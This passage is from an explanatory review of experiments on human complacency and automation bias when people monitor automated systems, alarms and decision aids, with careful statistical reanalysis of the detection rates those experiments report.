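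The comparison between the two constant levels is also weak, because an even split of the volunteers would have put only six people at each level. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 26 points to reach statistical significance, so a moderate effect of reliability could easily have gone unnoticed.

Later papers sometimes describe the finding differently. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites the 1993 article for the claim that complacency was greatest when the automation's reliability was high and constant. The Navy report supports the claim about constant reliability, but not high reliability.

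### Monitoring as the only task

In the other 1993 experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and long sessions of watching did not by themselves cause the misses. Parasuraman's volunteers missed large numbers of failures only when they had other work, unlike Mackworth's observers, who missed signals even with nothing else to do.

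Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats attention as central to complacency. According to Merritt and colleagues, the review argues that people who have both manual and automated tasks tend to favor the manual ones, which may be a rational choice if the automation is reliable.

The task battery gave people good reasons to make that choice. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) points out that even a short break from the joystick lets the circle drift far from the center. A missed gauge had no visible consequences, and the researchers had told the volunteers to concentrate on the other two tasks. Some of the misses may therefore reflect obedience to the instructions as much as complacency.

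The variable group had the same instructions as the constant groups and caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at anything else. This suggests that the constant groups could have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at their other tasks. The argument relies on the fuel and tracking scores being precise enough to show a decline, and the fuel scores may not have been. In another study in the Navy report, fuel management improved when the software took over a different task, but people's scores varied so much that the improvement was not statistically significant.

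In that study, people also overlooked problems in other kinds of automated work. The researchers automated one of the three tasks for each volunteer and added small irregularities, such as a slow drift of the circle or a delay in switching off a pump. Volunteers were supposed to note these and report them afterwards. They reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Each figure comes from only six people, and some of them may have noticed an irregularity but forgotten it before the researchers asked.

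In the comparison with manual control, people who monitored by hand had 16 malfunctions to find in each block, while those with automation had 2 or 7. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so some of the fall from over 75% to about 32% could come from the lower signal rate. The comparison between constant and variable reliability avoids this problem if the groups were of equal size, because both conditions then averaged 4.5 failures a block. But the Navy report gives no false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show whether the variable group was better at distinguishing a faulty gauge from a normal one or just more willing to press a key.

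People also missed malfunctions when they monitored by hand. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, a group without automation detected 73%, and the eight pilots had detected about 70%. A miss rate of 68% under automation therefore includes many failures that people would have missed anyway because they were busy.

### Does the level of reliability matter?

Another 1993 study, by May and colleagues, contradicts the finding that reliability made no difference. Merritt and colleagues report that its volunteers detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people who monitored by hand, so both studies found that automation made monitoring worse.

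Onnasch and colleagues tested four levels of alarm reliability with 65 students, who did the same three tasks for 30 minutes. One group had no help with the gauges. The other four groups had an alarm that caught from 68.75% to 93.75% of the malfunctions, depending on the group, and never gave a false alarm. The alarm only indicated that something was wrong, so the student still had to find the faulty gauge and press its key. The researchers told everyone that the three tasks were equally important.

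Together, the students and their alarms detected between 90.7% and 95.8% of malfunctions, and the differences between the four alarms were not significant. But this joint figure includes malfunctions that the alarm pointed out. With an alarm that catches 87.5% of malfunctions, a joint rate of 93.3% leaves 5.8 points for the student to have contributed, out of a possible 12.5. That makes a detection rate of 46% for the alarm's own misses. The same calculation for each group gives the last column of this table:

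| Alarm reliability | Alarm misses per student in 30 minutes | Malfunctions detected jointly | Alarm misses detected by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 15 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 12 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 95.8% | 33% |

These results are much closer to those of May and colleagues than the joint figures are. They are rough because the calculation assumes students acted on every alarm. If they failed to act on 2% of alarms, the rate for the most reliable alarm would be 63% instead of 33%, while the rate for the least reliable would rise only to 75%. The most reliable alarm also missed only three malfunctions per student. Still, the calculation shows how automation can improve the joint result even as people get worse at catching its failures.

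The students' average estimates of the alarms' reliability were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%, in the right order but a little too low for the two best alarms. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at the gauges more as the session went on, and by the end looked about as much as students with no alarm. Their tracking was the best of any group in the first ten minutes but then got worse, while the other groups' tracking improved.

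In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 participants work with a simulation of unmanned aircraft. It had three automated displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Every participant did the task under both low and high workload. They detected fewer failures when the workload was high, but their detection rate was nearly the same for all three displays.

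The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that participants divided their attention almost equally among the displays throughout the experiment. If each display handled the same number of events, the one with 70% reliability would fail six times as often as the one with 95%, so participants could have caught more failures by looking at it more. Foroughi and colleagues concluded that people by default trust or distrust the system as a whole, without adjusting their trust for each part.

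This may explain why reliability mattered so little in their experiment. Participants who treat three displays as one system will check them all at a rate that suits their average reliability. The students in Onnasch and colleagues' study each had one alarm to learn about, and they adjusted to it. An operator with a dozen automated systems is more like Foroughi's participants, and might give the least reliable system too little attention.

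Foroughi and colleagues also found that participants overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms. A miss leaves the display looking as if nothing had happened, with no alarm to draw attention. All the failures in Parasuraman's experiments were misses, so their low detection rates should not be applied to automation that mostly gives false alarms.

### Failure rates in the laboratory and in use

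The automation in these experiments failed far more often than any airline would accept from an autopilot. At 87.5% reliability, Parasuraman's volunteers met a failure every five minutes on average, and at 56.25% about every 86 seconds. We might therefore learn little from these experiments about how people monitor reliable automation.

The objection is fair, but detection rates could well be lower in real systems than in these studies, because real failures are rarer. Frequent failures also remind people that the automation can fail. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance with automation that was between 99% and 100% reliable.

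Bailey's *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004) tested how well people monitored a simulated aircraft display while flying by hand when the automation had more realistic levels of reliability. These levels severely impaired monitoring. Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. According to Onnasch and colleagues, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used reliability levels of 87%, 98% and 99.7% and ran three sessions of about 100 minutes each. As reliability rose, people detected fewer of the automation's misses and took longer to respond.

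These results strongly suggest that reliability affects monitoring over at least part of its range. The null result in the 1992 report comes from comparing two rather unreliable systems, probably with very few people. It is less clear whether experience helps. Bailey found that monitoring of highly reliable systems worsened with experience, while Onnasch and colleagues report that time on task made no difference in the 2007 article. Neither account suggests that people learn to monitor such systems better just by using them.

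Higher reliability also makes detection much harder to measure. If 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes, automation that is 99.7% reliable fails about once every three and a half hours. A volunteer would have to work nearly 70 hours to encounter the 20 failures that Parasuraman's high-reliability group encountered in 100 minutes. Researchers who want realistic failure rates therefore have to accept very few failures per person, as Molloy and Parasuraman did in 1996 when they made the automation fail only once.

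## Experiments in which the automation fails once or twice

Some researchers have cut the number of failures to one or two per person, so that volunteers have only seen the automation work before the first failure. The experimenter can't get more observations by repeating the test with the same people, because anyone who has noticed a failure knows that one can happen and what it looks like.

Vigilance researchers used this design before anyone applied it to automation. In 1970 Loeb and Binford had people listen to a series of noise pulses in which one pulse an hour was louder than the others. Mackworth's observers had at least 24 signals an hour, so one of Loeb and Binford's listeners would have needed at least 24 hours to supply as many observations as one of Mackworth's observers did in an hour.

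### A conflict alert that missed two conflicts

In the 1980s the FAA was planning software that would warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft might come into conflict. Controllers would still have to catch any conflict the software missed. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether these warnings would make people worse at finding conflicts themselves.

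Forty students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, with each aircraft's altitude shown beside it. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. A student without help had to compare the numbers to notice this, and then decide whether the two aircraft were on a collision course. If the student didn't respond to an event within 90 seconds, the display went back to normal.

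Half the students had an alert that pointed out pairs of aircraft at the same altitude, and the other half had to find all 24 pairs themselves. The researchers told the students with the alert that it would miss a few pairs and that catching these was an important part of the job. It missed two, one during the first half hour and one near the end of the session, so it was about 92% reliable but failed only once an hour.

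Twenty students had the alert, and each faced two conflicts that it missed. They caught 35 of these 40 conflicts, and the students without the alert caught 36 of the same 40. Everyone in both groups caught the early conflict, so all nine misses were on the one at the end, which 75% of students with the alert and 80% of those without it caught.

Thackray and Touchstone had expected the alert to cause more misses, especially late in the session, and concluded that it did not. But with 20 people in each group, the result for late in the session is compatible with a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 percentage points better with the alert to 31 points worse.

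Students with the alert did take longer to find the early conflict, averaging 28.2 seconds against 14.1 for the others. Their times also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds against 7, because some of them took very long. For the conflict near the end, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, not a significant difference.

The students with the alert were still looking at the screen, since both groups found the Xs equally quickly throughout the two hours and missed none of them. The most likely explanation is that students with the alert looked at the aircraft as often as the others did but compared the aircraft's altitudes less. If so, a person can be complacent about one kind of failure while still watching the display closely enough to notice another.

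Lack of practice may also have slowed the students who had the alert. By the time of the early conflict, they had not had to find a pair on their own since the training session, while the students without the alert had already found several. Those with the alert had received only about four alerts during the session itself, so the slowdown did not require long experience with a reliable machine.

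The alert still helped with the 22 pairs it caught. Students found these in 6.6 seconds on average and did not slow down over the session. Without the alert, the average time to find a pair rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 seconds in the second.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed attentive because they saw themselves as the computer's backup. Both groups gave similar ratings of effort and attentiveness, and both were far more bored by the end. Parasuraman's team instead attributed the result to the short sessions, but this is not very convincing, since the students worked for two hours without a break, as long as all four sessions of the team's own experiment combined. The team also pointed to the lack of other tasks, which is a better explanation, and Molloy and Parasuraman tested its effect on the detection of single failures.

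### One failure in each half-hour session

In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, 36 students each completed two 30-minute sessions, and the automation failed once per session. One group monitored gauges while doing other tasks, another monitored only the gauges, and a third had a simpler monitoring task.

The students had first practised without automation. Detection fell from 83% during practice to 58% in the group with several tasks, and to 42% in the group with the simple task. When the gauges were the only task, it fell from 100% to 88%, which was not significant. If each group had 12 students, and therefore 24 failures to find, the rates with automation correspond to 14, 10 and 21 detections.

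The difference between 58% and 88% agrees with Parasuraman's earlier finding that people monitor gauges well when they have nothing else to do. But the students with the simplest task missed more than half of the failures, much like observers in traditional vigilance experiments. Having other work is therefore not the only reason that people miss single failures.

It is less clear whether the simple task was really worse than doing several tasks at once. With 24 observations in each group, the 95% intervals are roughly 39% to 76% for several tasks and 24% to 61% for the simple task. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat two observations from the same student as if they came from different students.

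The comparison with practice is more seriously flawed because the practice block lasted five minutes and the sessions with automation lasted 30, so the fall in detection combines the effect of automation with the effect of a longer watch. Signals were also more frequent in practice, where even one malfunction in five minutes is equivalent to 12 an hour, while the automation failed only twice an hour. Thackray and Touchstone had a better control group, which watched the same aircraft for the same two hours without the alert. They found almost no difference in detection rates between the groups.

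Time on watch can't easily explain all of Molloy and Parasuraman's results. The students who had only gauges to monitor also went from a five-minute practice to 30-minute sessions, and their detection fell by just 12 points. But a longer watch may do more harm to people who are also doing other tasks, and measuring that effect would require a group that did those tasks for 30 minutes without automation.

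Students were less likely to catch a failure that came late in a session than one that came early. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment had the same pattern, with all the misses in the last half hour. A vigilance decrement can therefore occur even when there is only one signal to find. The size of the decrement here is very uncertain, because splitting one group's 24 observations into early and late failures leaves about 12 of each, so a single response changes the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

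The students with several tasks caught 58% of single failures, while Parasuraman's volunteers with constant reliability had caught only about 32% of repeated ones. If rarity were the main cause of misses, the students should have caught the smaller share. A detection rate from frequent failures therefore can't simply be adjusted downward to estimate the rate for rare ones. The comparison doesn't show that people find rare failures easier to detect, because the two experiments may have differed in their instructions or scoring.

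### Automation that is almost always right

Half an hour gives people little time to learn that a machine is reliable. In addition to the reliability tests described earlier, Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, examined how well people detected a single automation failure over three sessions, or about five hours of monitoring while flying by hand. People performed worse with the more mentally demanding displays, and in Bailey's dissertation, people's monitoring of these displays kept getting worse with experience.

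This seems to conflict with Molloy and Parasuraman's result, in which the simplest task had the lowest detection rate. Workload may explain the difference, though neither experiment tested this directly. Bailey and Scerbo's participants were already busy flying, so a harder display added to their workload. For a person with nothing else to do, a harder display may make the work more interesting and so improve detection.

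The lowest detection rate for a single failure comes from a much shorter experiment. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people supervise automation that searched three sensor feeds. The automation made only two errors in 40 minutes, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%.

Participants overlooked the automation miss about twice as often as the false alarm, which is close to the factor of 2.5 that Foroughi and colleagues found in 2019 with displays that failed repeatedly. The agreement is useful because the 2021 result depends on just one example of each kind of error, and participants might have overlooked the miss because it was small or came at a busy moment.

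The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted the automation. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. The rise makes sense, since an unnoticed failure looks like another few minutes of correct work, and so like more evidence that the machine is reliable. People who miss one failure may therefore become more likely to miss the next.

Eye tracking showed that people who caught the false alarm moved their eyes in a more complex pattern than those who missed it. People who detected the failures also looked longer at the center feed and returned to it more often. The researchers proposed monitoring operators in real time and giving extra help to those who need it.

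For that to work, the difference in eye movements has to appear before the failure. But the researchers compared scan patterns from one minute before the failure began to one minute after. Someone who has just noticed a false alarm has good reason to look around the display more, so detecting the failure could have partly caused the complex pattern.

"Near-perfect" describes the automation's reliability better than it describes how rarely participants met a failure. Two failures in 40 minutes is three an hour, more than in either of the older experiments in this table:

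| Experiment | Failures per person | Time monitoring | Failures per hour | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone, with the alert | 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 100% for the first, 75% for the second |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, gauges and other tasks | 2 | 1 hour | 2 | 58% |
| Foroughi and colleagues, near-perfect automation | 2 | 40 minutes | 3 | 34% for the miss, 67% for the false alarm |

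The experiment with the rarest failures, at the top of the table, had the highest detection rate. It would have had the lowest if the signal rate were the main influence. Its students had 90 seconds to respond and no separate task. They also had 12 sets of Xs to find during the two hours, which gave them a reason to keep scanning even when the alert was working. Operators may do worse when the automation's failures are the only signals they have to find.

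### The first-failure effect

Researchers use the term "first-failure effect" when people detect the first automation failure they encounter less well than later ones. In *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, Wickens and Xu (2002) reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and separated the harm to performance from the first failure from the harm caused by later ones. They found that the automation's reliability was only weakly related to how much its failures harmed performance.

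The first failure may help to explain why that relationship is weak. Until it happens, someone using automation that is 90% reliable and someone using automation that is 99% reliable have both seen only successes, though the second person has probably seen a longer run of them. Reliability can affect what people have learned from experience only after they have noticed a failure.

In experiments with repeated failures, the first one hardly affects the average detection rate. Each of Parasuraman's volunteers whose automation was 87.5% reliable met 20 failures while it was on, so missing the first would lower a volunteer's detection rate by only 5 percentage points. But for operators of very reliable equipment, the first failure may be the only one they meet.

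The response times in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment are a weaker example of the effect than they first appear. Students with the alert were 14.1 seconds slower than the others on the first missed conflict and only 2.1 seconds slower on the second, but the gap narrowed mainly because the students without the alert slowed down by almost 10 seconds. Those with the alert became only slightly faster, going from 28.2 to 26.0 seconds.

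The students with the alert may have learned from the first failure to check more carefully, which would have offset the slowing that usually comes with a long watch. Or everyone may have been comparing altitudes at about the same slow pace by the end of two hours, whatever had happened earlier. All 20 students with the alert caught the first conflict and five missed the second, which is the opposite of a first-failure effect.

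The second automation failure a person meets always comes later in the watch than the first. Experience of a failure should improve detection, while time on watch tends to make it worse. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving two groups an identical failure after an hour, with only one group having met another failure earlier. But if many people missed the earlier failure, they would have learned nothing from it, and the comparison would underestimate the value of experience. Counting only the people who noticed it would not solve the problem, since they may have been better monitors from the start. A fairer test would make the earlier failure impossible to miss.

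People can also learn that automation might fail without seeing it fail. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) used instructions to change how reliable people expected a simulated air traffic control system to be. The automation missed one conflict, and people detected the miss better if they were expecting low reliability at the time. They had not seen the automation fail before, so the difference came from the instructions. Trust in the automation rose over time before the failure.

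This suggests that part of the first-failure effect comes from expectations and that a warning can reduce it. But to give a useful warning, somebody has to know when the automation is more likely to fail. A general statement that the system is imperfect is much less informative. Thackray and Touchstone gave their students such a statement, and the students with the alert still took twice as long as the others to find the first missed conflict.

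### How uncertain a single-failure rate is

A detection rate of 34% among 73 people corresponds to 25 detections. The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty starts with the standard error of a proportion:

√(0.342 × 0.658 / 73) = 0.056

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.109, or about 11 percentage points in each direction, for a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 45%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small groups, gives 24% to 46%. The true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about one in four to nearly one in two.

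The same method gives an interval of 56% to 77% for the 49 people who caught the false alarm. There is thus quite strong evidence that people found the false alarm easier to catch than the miss, although neither detection rate is very precise.

Experiments measure a group's average detection rate much more precisely when each person meets many failures. If each of the 73 people had met 20 failures, and their individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the group's average would extend about 5 points in each direction. An experiment with one failure per person would need about 345 people to reach that precision.

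Comparing two designs also takes many people. If a new display raised the detection rate for a single failure from 34% to 50%, researchers would need about 145 people with each display to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 20 in each group, as in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, they would usually miss an improvement of that size. Recent experiments have had larger samples. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), for example, describes an air traffic control experiment with 192 people in which the automation failed once.

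Adding participants reduces only the uncertainty that comes from differences among people. If everyone meets the same failure at the same moment, the result also depends on how visible that failure is and what else is happening on the screen. Testing a thousand people could give a precise detection rate for that one failure and still reveal little about other failures. Thackray and Touchstone partly addressed this by having the alert miss one pair of conflicts for half the students and a different pair for the rest. Testing many failures, each with a different group, would help more but would require many more participants.

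## Experiments with alarms and decision aids that give wrong advice

Thackray and Touchstone's conflict alert could fail only by not going off. Many alarms and decision aids can also give wrong advice, so experiments on them count two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the aid did not signal it. A commission error is following wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. People in these experiments usually have a task they could do without the aid, so researchers can measure how the aid helps and harms their performance.

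### Omission and commission errors

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simplified aircraft on a computer. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and four related studies, describes the task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed a button each time the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. If a student missed a red-zone reading, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and gauges.

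The students faced 100 events over about 67 minutes of flying. The aid stayed silent for six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had warned the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that their other instruments were always right. Anyone who checked those instruments could have avoided every error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives the published rates as 41% and 3%. Students followed wrong instructions even more often, an average of 3.92 out of six (65%), and only one student followed none.

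Skitka concluded that the aid itself causes omission errors, since both groups did the same tasks and faced the same six events. But students without the aid had to find all 100 events, about 90 an hour, while students with it had to find only the six it missed, about five an hour. Some of the extra misses may come from this lower signal rate, as in Parasuraman's comparison with manual control.

The 3% also overstates how well students did without the aid. For the six critical events, the researchers counted any button press as noticing, even the wrong one. On the 88 ordinary events, where only correct responses counted, students without the aid got about 72 (82%) right.

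Students with the aid got 83 of those 88 right. Over all 100 events, they gave 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the others, so the aid did more good than harm. That would change if it were wrong often enough. On each ordinary event, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points. It lowered the chance by 38 points on each event it missed, and by about 65 points on each wrong instruction, if we assume that students without the aid would have made no error there. With both kinds of failure equally common, gains and losses balance when the aid is wrong on about 20% of events. (This assumes that people would go on following the aid just as much, which is unlikely. Wickens and Dixon later pooled many studies and put the break-even point nearer 30%.)

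The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, though this may only mean that students who caught more of its failures had more failures to remember. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

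The explanations Aviation Today lists include avoiding mental effort, working less hard when a task is shared, and treating the computer as an authority. The experiment cannot distinguish between these. It gives slight evidence against the idea that people neglect automated tasks to do better at manual ones, because students with the aid did not keep the symbol on target significantly better than students without it.

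Similar errors occur in other tasks and among professionals, including the airline pilots Mosier and colleagues tested. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that, compared with working without an aid, people in an air traffic control task were more accurate when the aid's advice was correct and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Reliance and compliance

In 2001 Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm: reliance, while it is silent, and compliance, when it sounds. Someone who relies on an alarm fully takes silence to mean that all is well and gets on with other work. Someone who complies fully drops everything else and responds. Meyer's distinction implies that people will rely less on an alarm that often misses problems, and check for themselves, but will comply less with one that often sounds for nothing, responding slowly or not at all. Like a human observer,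 an alarm has a criterion for how much evidence it needs before it responds, so designers have to trade misses against false alarms.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens tested the prediction with two experiments. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with the help of an alert. More frequent misses by the automation reduced only reliance, as predicted, but more frequent false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance. The effect of false alarms on reliance was uncertain because the measures of performance on the other tasks were not sensitive enough.

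Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. Each pilot flew the drone to a series of targets, inspected them with a camera, and watched for small camouflaged targets on the way. Ten times during the experiment, a system gauge showed a failure for 30 seconds.

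One group of pilots had no alert and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alerts that made four errors each, which the researchers described as 60% reliable. One of these alerts gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told the pilots whether to expect mainly false alarms or mainly misses.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
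|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures detected when busy with the camera | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Mean response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time spent looking at the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When pilots weren't busy, every group detected all the gauge failures. When they were busy, pilots with either unreliable alert did worse than pilots with no alert. The false-alarm-prone alert signaled nine of the ten failures, so its 42% mostly reflects how pilots responded to true alarms. Pilots in that group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two groups with alerts.

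Pilots with the miss-prone alert looked at the gauges more than anyone else and seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, although the differences in targets found were not statistically significant. The extra looking did not help them detect more gauge failures. But the researchers measured how much pilots looked at the gauges when they weren't busy, and pilots missed failures only when they were busy. They may have stopped checking the gauges once they had a target to inspect.

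With only ten failures per pilot and roughly ten pilots in each group, these rates are imprecise. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used far more failures but a different task. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded for all 40 of these failures, but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

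Dixon and colleagues report how often students agreed with each aid when it was right and when it was wrong. The first two columns of this table follow from those figures:

| Aid | Failures that students reported | Healthy trials that students reported as failures | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 7% | 3.20 |
| Miss-prone | 96% | 18% | 2.61 |
| False-alarm-prone | 93% | 30% | 2.04 |

The unreliable aids hardly lowered detection rates. They did harm mainly through false reports, which brought d′ below the 3.03 of students who had no aid. Students also took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid.

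The students accepted 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the automation misses, whereas Foroughi and colleagues' participants caught false alarms much more often than misses. The design of the task may explain the difference. The miss-prone aid was silent in 72 trials, and the gauge failed in 32 of these, so the students could not rely on silence and had to watch the gauge themselves. They also knew in advance which error to expect, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. Skitka's students got no such feedback, and their aid missed only six events in over an hour, so silence usually meant that nothing was wrong.

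In the joystick task, false alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm. Yet even on trials with no failure and no alarm, they kept the target centered less well than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust everything the aid does.

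People also reject good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an aid for avoiding ship collisions was 87% reliable, but people followed it only 71% of the time. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right, the usual rule at sea, and 63% of its recommendations to break that rule by turning left. The ships passed each other at more than twice the distance when people followed the aid. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people fell furthest short of the best possible use of an aid when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A low rate of commission errors therefore does not prove good judgement, because a person who ignored all advice would make no such errors.

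### Aids that get worse without notice

Each aid described so far was as reliable at the end of its experiment as at the start. In real use, an aid can become less reliable, for example when a sensor wears out or the weather changes. To detect this, the user has to notice that errors have become more frequent. A single error isn't enough, because an imperfect aid makes some errors even before it deteriorates.

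In 2026, Tan, Xu and Ma tested whether 60 people would notice a decline in the reliability of an automated aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. Participants checked the aid's judgement of each screen. Each person completed 12 scenarios, which began with at least 60 screens to show them whether the aid was 75% or 90% reliable. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, and participants had to press a "Failure" button if they thought it had declined. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others.

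A second article, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed the results to find how large a drop people needed before they reported it. The researchers fitted curves that relate the probability P of a report to the size L of the drop in percentage points:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bL))

The value a sets how often people report a decline when there has been none, and b sets how quickly reports increase with the size of the drop. P reaches 50% when L = −a/b. After 100 screens with an aid that began at 75%, a was −0.788 and b was 0.312, which gives a threshold of 2.5 points. Putting the other drops into the same formula gives the rest of this table:

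| Initial reliability | Reports with no drop | Reports with a 5-point drop | Reports with a 10-point drop | Drop needed for 50% to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% | 4.6 points |

The difference between the two thresholds is statistically reliable. Tan and colleagues suggest that experience with a good aid makes people more likely to dismiss its first errors as chance. This is probably right, but the lower threshold for the 75% aid doesn't mean that people were better at judging it. With that aid, people also reported a decline in 31% of cases where there was none. If we treat those reports as false alarms, people were better at detecting a 5-point drop with the 90% aid (d′ of about 1.5) than with the 75% aid (about 1.0).

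One reason is that the same drop in accuracy is easier to detect when the aid makes fewer errors. A fall from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors in 100 screens from 10 to 15, while a fall from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30. If errors occurred at random, even a person who counted every one would have a sensitivity (d′) of only about 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from random variation in the number of errors and would remain however closely people watched.

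Larger drops also took time to notice. According to the curves, a person using either aid had about a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point drop within 20 screens and about a 50% chance within 40. Over 40 screens, an aid whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80% would make about eight errors instead of four. These percentages describe a typical participant, and people differed greatly in how readily they pressed the button. All of them knew that a decline was possible and had just seen how the aid normally performed, so an operator without either advantage would probably take longer.

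Asking people about an aid after every decision shows in more detail how their opinion of it changes. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students classified ships with an aid. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. In one experiment, the aid's reliability fell without warning from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions. Across the experiments, estimates moved toward the true reliability after a delay but never quite reached it. Whether the aid had just been right or wrong also had a large effect on the estimates.

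Strickland and colleagues compared several models of how people learn an aid's reliability. In one of the simplest, a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result, with a correct answer counting as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If the fraction is a tenth and the estimate is 90%, one error lowers the estimate to 81%. If the aid's true reliability falls to 70%, the estimate will take about seven decisions on average to fall from 90% to 80%, which is halfway. A larger fraction would shorten the delay but make the person overreact to isolated errors.

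### People who check AI output

Some experiments ask people for their own answer, show them a machine's answer, and then let them change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) used this method with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft in a military task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to follow its advice too readily, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Because the participants were members of the public, the results are weak evidence about trained military personnel.

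*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which pathologists judged whether the percentage of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in only 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and right advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

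The rate was lower still in a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%) and that improvements were more common.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because the pathology studies divided the harmful changes by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. By that method, Skitka's students made 3.92 commission errors in 100 events, or about 4%. To know how well people catch wrong advice, we need to divide by the number of times the advice was wrong.

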